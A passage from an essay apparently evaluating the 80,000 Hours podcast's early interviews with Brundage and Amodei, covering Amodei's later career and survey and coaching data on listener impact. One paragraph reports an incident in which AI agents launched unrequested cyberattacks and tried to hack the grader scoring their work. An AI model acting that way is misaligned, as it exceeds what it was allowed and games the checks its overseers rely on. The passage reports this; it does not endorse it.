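Amodei said the joint paper with DeepMind was partly an attempt to get the two organisations working together, since people who know each other can settle disagreements before they turn into the kind of race Brundage had described. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. He admitted that getting many more organisations to do the same wouldn't be easy.

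On safety grounds alone, Amodei thought more time before AGI was always good, but might not be very useful. Some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush. Wiblin compared this to a student who will write the essay the night before, whenever it is due. Amodei used to argue on political grounds for building AGI soon, while the world was fairly peaceful, but the past year had made him doubt that it was peaceful. He also said he had no control over the pace of the field.

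### What became of these positions

OpenAI did later start selling products. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns, and in 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Amodei had told Wiblin he wanted to stay at OpenAI until AGI. He rose to vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), then left and co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. He had also said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market debut on record, and Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls him a billionaire.

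Preference learning worked well. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites a 2020 paper on summarising text, which Amodei and Christiano co-wrote, and a later one on training language models to follow instructions. Developers went on to use preference learning to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view that work on weak systems can carry over to stronger ones.

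It did not end reward hacking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei was writing about a competitor, but he said similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. The boat had only exploited the rules of its game, while these agents targeted the scoring system itself. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that sufficiently capable systems could do this.

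In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

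This is more consistent with the 2017 interview than it looks, because he said then that extra time might only help near the end, and he now thinks the end is near. In September, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models. The bacteria comparison partly supports the people who doubted his experiments, since the systems he was studying in 2017 were far weaker than those of 2023.

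The bigger change is that Amodei, who could say in 2017 that the pace of AI was beyond his control, now runs one of the companies that set it. He acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also push others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks small. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all when Amodei's company is winning the race. The six-week delay is also short by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

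## What records, surveys and listeners say about the podcast's effect

The claim that long interviews introduced effective altruists to AI risk could mean that listeners first heard of the problem there, that they understood it better afterwards, or that some changed careers because of it. 80,000 Hours mostly tracked career changes. The surveys are more useful for learning what effective altruists already believed and how they had come across the movement.

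### From content to coaching to a new career

80,000 Hours moved people into its priority paths mainly by coaching them. For September 2017, a typical month near the end of that year, 80,000 Hours published these figures:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Visited the website | 162,640 |
| Spent at least five minutes on a career review or problem profile | 3,042 |
| Applied for coaching | 225 |
| Were among the applicants staff most wanted to coach | 43 |
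| Had coaching | 41 |
| Would probably make a plan change rated 10 within 18 months | 8 |

The count starts with the website, so it leaves out anyone who only listened to the podcast. Over the whole year, staff found 274 people they particularly wanted to coach, and 132 of them (48%) came through an appeal in online content. Another 62 (23%) came through Effective Altruism Global conferences, and staff didn't know where 40 others came from. The published figures don't separate podcast episodes from articles.

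New plan changes rated 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. More than 15 people were in graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and one of them had already published a paper.

The podcast can't have caused much of this, because people took about two years on average to go from first using the website to reporting a change rated 10. Most of those who reported one in 2017 had therefore started using the website in about 2015. An episode could still have helped some of them decide, but 80,000 Hours didn't mention the podcast when it described how the AI safety group came to make their changes. Over half of the group had a similar story. They were in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and had come across effective altruism without getting involved. They read the organisation's material on AI safety, found it much more concrete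 about next steps than anything else, and applied for coaching.

80,000 Hours cited its written guide and conversations with staff as examples of what had helped people move into AI policy. It named the podcast only in connection with biological risks. It also concluded that online content alone wasn't enough for the biggest changes, and that some in-person contact was "basically necessary". On this view, an interview could prompt or support such a change but would rarely be its whole cause.

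The case for a broader influence is stronger. 80,000 Hours believed that its work developing and promoting the idea of careers in AI policy and strategy had helped cause a significant shift in what effective altruists worked on. The Brundage interview was part of that promotion, along with the guide and the coaching, but nobody measured how much each contributed.

80,000 Hours published the first figures for the podcast itself a year later, in its review of 2018. It reported that the show had grown from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers that year, with 34 new episodes, and that the average listener who started an episode heard more than half of it. Staff thought the show suited the people they most wanted to coach, because many who had already made large plan changes said they were fans. This is evidence that the right people liked the show, but it is little evidence that the show had changed them.

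New plan changes rated 10 fell from 50 to 38 in the same year, while the audience nearly quadrupled. Changes rated 100, a category the organisation had added for larger shifts, rose from 2 to 10. The fall in changes rated 10 could have happened even if the podcast was working, because the organisation lost a team member for over six months, probably rated changes more strictly, and expected new content to take more than a year to have an effect. Still, the number of subscribers was a poor guide to the number of career changes.

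### What effective altruists already thought about AI

The EA Survey, a volunteer-led survey of people who identify at least loosely with effective altruism, opened on 19 April 2017 and closed on 16 June (McGeoch and Hurford, 2017, *EA Survey 2017 Series*). The Brundage interview came out 11 days before the survey closed, and the Amodei interview five weeks after. The answers therefore describe the movement just before the podcast could have had much effect.

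AI risk was already familiar by then. McCormick (2017) reported in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that 237 respondents, or about 16%, considered AI the top priority, compared with 601, or nearly 41%, for global poverty. But 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% of those elsewhere rated AI as a top or near-top priority. The overall figure is about 45%, since few respondents lived in the Bay Area.

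Opposition had also fallen before the show began. In the 2014 and 2015 surveys, about 16% of respondents wanted the movement to spend nothing on AI, but by 2017 only about 6% did. Some respondents had also been donating to the cause. Among donors, MIRI, the institute whose mathematical approach Amodei contrasted with his own, was the more popular of the two far-future organisations the survey listed.

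The sample behind these figures was not random. McGeoch and Hurford warned that the groups they recruited from favoured different causes, so too many answers from one website could distort the totals, and they had no way of knowing the true mix. Still, only an enormous error would make it plausible that most effective altruists had never heard of AI risk. More than half of respondents did not put AI at or near the top, so there were still plenty of people a good interview might persuade.

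Effective altruists could also learn about the subject in several other places. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* found that LessWrong was the second most common way respondents had first heard of effective altruism, after personal contacts. It had been the most common in 2014, at 39%. LessWrong users had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI for years, so people who discovered effective altruism there probably came across the idea early.

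Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out since 2014, and 80,000 Hours had its own article on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had also already released an interview with Amodei. For someone who knew this material, the two episodes could add detail, practical career advice and the chance to hear a researcher answer doubts.

Support for work on AI risk kept growing. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that around 70% of respondents to the 2024 survey rated it a top or near-top priority. Between 1,795 and 1,877 people rated each cause, according to *EA Survey 2024*. The podcast may have contributed to the rise from 45% seven years earlier, but the surveys can't separate its effect from other changes over that period. The movement's membership changed, and hundreds of millions of people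 began holding conversations with AI systems such as ChatGPT.

### How people found the movement

The share of survey respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 7.2% (94 people) in 2017 to 9.6% in 2019, 12.8% in 2020 and 15.8% in 2024. If these newcomers came through the podcast, they might well have first heard about AI risk there.

In *EA Survey 2019*, few respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism from the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Moss analysed answers from 2,137 people, 5.6% of whom had first heard of the movement from a podcast. Of the 115 who gave details, 59% mentioned Sam Harris's show and only about one person (1%) mentioned the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Respondents could choose 80,000 Hours as a separate answer, which might have hidden some listeners, but few of the 92 people who chose it and gave details mentioned the podcast either.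 Moss suggested that the podcast might matter more to people who already knew of effective altruism, and noted that many respondents brought it up when asked what kept people in the movement.

The results were similar the next year, when Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* received 1,912 answers to the same question. Among people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast, and Sam Harris's accounted for 59% of those who gave details. Long interviews could bring people into the movement, but the ones that did were mostly on shows other than the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

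The totals for 80,000 Hours also depend on who fills in the survey. A quarter of the 2020 respondents had followed a link from the organisation. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours falls from 12.8% to about 8%. Rethink Priorities called excluding them an extreme over-correction, because people who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours are more likely to follow its links. The true figure is probably between the two. Similarly, the 2018 survey found that 25% of people who joined that year had come through 80,000 Hours, but Moss's figure a year later was 17%.

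When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61% of respondents said they had already heard of effective altruism when they found the organisation, and 59% counted AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems. Staff had advertised the survey twice on the podcast and written personally to people they had helped, so the respondents probably liked the organisation more than most users did.

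In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed a more select group, people who were doing or considering work on long-term risks, and asked what had most increased their expected impact on the world. They listed 867 factors, of which slightly under half were clearly connected with effective altruism or related communities. The results combined coaching, the website and any other contact with 80,000 Hours in a single category, so they can't be used to determine the podcast's separate effect.

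The best figure on the show's influence comes from a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey about what had interested people in work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. The podcast team quoted this figure while recruiting staff, but Open Philanthropy had collected the answers. It is good evidence that the show as a whole affected people who care about these risks, but the first interviews with Brundage and Amodei were a tiny part of the six years of episodes available by 2023.

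In the 2024 EA Survey, about 15% of men and 10% of women named the podcast among the things that had most helped them to have an impact. The question covered only the previous 12 months, so the answers don't measure the podcast's effect in 2017.

### Listeners' own accounts

Harris, the producer, made the strongest claim about careers. In the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours released, he said a lot of people had changed career just from listening. He gave no numbers or names. He also said the overwhelming majority listened for entertainment, and that after a couple of years some of them would realise their view of the world had changed and they should perhaps work on "that AI stuff".

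His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 review. Staff wrote in it that people had found jobs through the organisation's job board, and that this might mean it could now produce changes rated 10 with online content alone, which it hadn't managed before. So they didn't believe the podcast had produced such changes up to that point. Harris was speaking about three years later and may have meant more recent listeners or smaller changes. If he was right that people are persuaded slowly, over many episodes, it would be difficult to credit any one interview.

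The named cases in that review suggest causes other than the podcast. Cullen, a Harvard law student already interested in effective altruism, had been planning to donate from a corporate law salary or to work on environmental or prison law. Cullen applied for advice in 2017, and a coach, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the institute where Brundage had worked. Cullen was the kind of person the first episode was meant for, but 80,000 Hours credited coaching. Michael Page, who became an adviser on AI policy at OpenAI, had left a legal career after reading an article. Cassidy, a doctor who moved into biological risks, found the website through a Google search.

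The show's website carries an undated testimonial from a listener, Steven Bills, who wrote that the podcast had "substantially changed how I think about the entire world". Bills doesn't mention a specific episode, and none of these people named the Brundage or Amodei interview.

A detailed account from a listener who was persuaded would help show that an episode could change a person's mind, and which argument did it. It couldn't show how often that happened, because listeners who weren't persuaded don't write testimonials. People also find it hard to know what they would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours had this problem with its own cases, and reduced its estimates by anywhere from less than 20% to more than 80% to allow for people who would have made the same change anyway or a few years later.

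### Worries about doing harm

If the podcast influenced careers, it could have changed some for the worse. In 2017, 80,000 Hours worried that its online material might draw unqualified people into fields where it is easy to do damage, and gave AI policy as an example. Wiblin had raised a similar worry with Brundage. The organisation's answer was to emphasise expertise more, choose more carefully whom to coach, and be more open about ways of causing harm.

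Choosing applicants more carefully helps only with people who ask for coaching. In September 2017, the organisation coached 41 of 225 applicants, and the rest could still enter the field without advice. Warnings in an episode reach everyone who listens to it, so they were probably the more useful measure for a podcast.

Another worry was that people would aim for very competitive work, such as AI safety research, then burn out or become disillusioned. 80,000 Hours replied that it told people to test their suitability first and keep other options open. Someone who takes a master's degree in machine learning and finds that safety research doesn't suit them is still in a good position. This answer is convincing for technical work, because many employers want the same skills, but less reassuring for someone who has spent two years preparing for one of the few jobs in AI policy.

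80,000 Hours also knew it might put people off effective altruism, either by recommending a narrow range of careers and causes or by turning them down for coaching. It could also be accused of elitism, since its typical top applicant might have studied computer science at one of the world's best 20 universities, and its full-time core team in 2017 consisted of seven white men. It defended the focus on a few people by estimating that a handful of very large plan changes accounted for over half its impact. It called the lack of diversity a mistake and made hiring someone from an underrepresented group a priority for 2018.

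Some outside advisers thought 80,000 Hours' content could sound like a sales pitch or seem too credulous. Staff guessed that the advisers mostly meant older material, such as the career guide, rather than the podcast. Staff admitted that they could easily count the people their content attracted but not the people it drove away. In 2018 they began recording cases where they had made someone's career worse or led someone to have a negative impact, and found four small ones. That number is probably too low, because they had so little information about people who stopped listening.

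### A larger audience and a turn to AI

By 2025 the show had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, roughly 30 times as many as at the start of 2018. It had also come to focus mainly on AI, and the team expected around 80% of episodes to cover it for the foreseeable future, compared with two of the first fifteen.

Some long-standing listeners were unhappy about this. One had recommended the show to dozens of people when it covered a wide range of topics, but had stopped recommending it since. Another argued that it now appealed only to people who already thought AI was very important, and couldn't imagine anyone taking up AI work because of it. The team replied that it had also worried about becoming narrow and repetitive, but that its strategy had changed and the show would probably never interest effective altruists as much as it once had.

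Most of the podcast's 2025 subscribers arrived after 2017, often for other guests, and someone can subscribe for years without playing the early episodes, so the size of the 2025 audience doesn't show how many people heard Brundage or Amodei in 2017. The podcast's turn to AI isn't evidence of the interviews' influence either, because the team was responding to rapid progress in AI and the decisions it was forcing on governments and companies.
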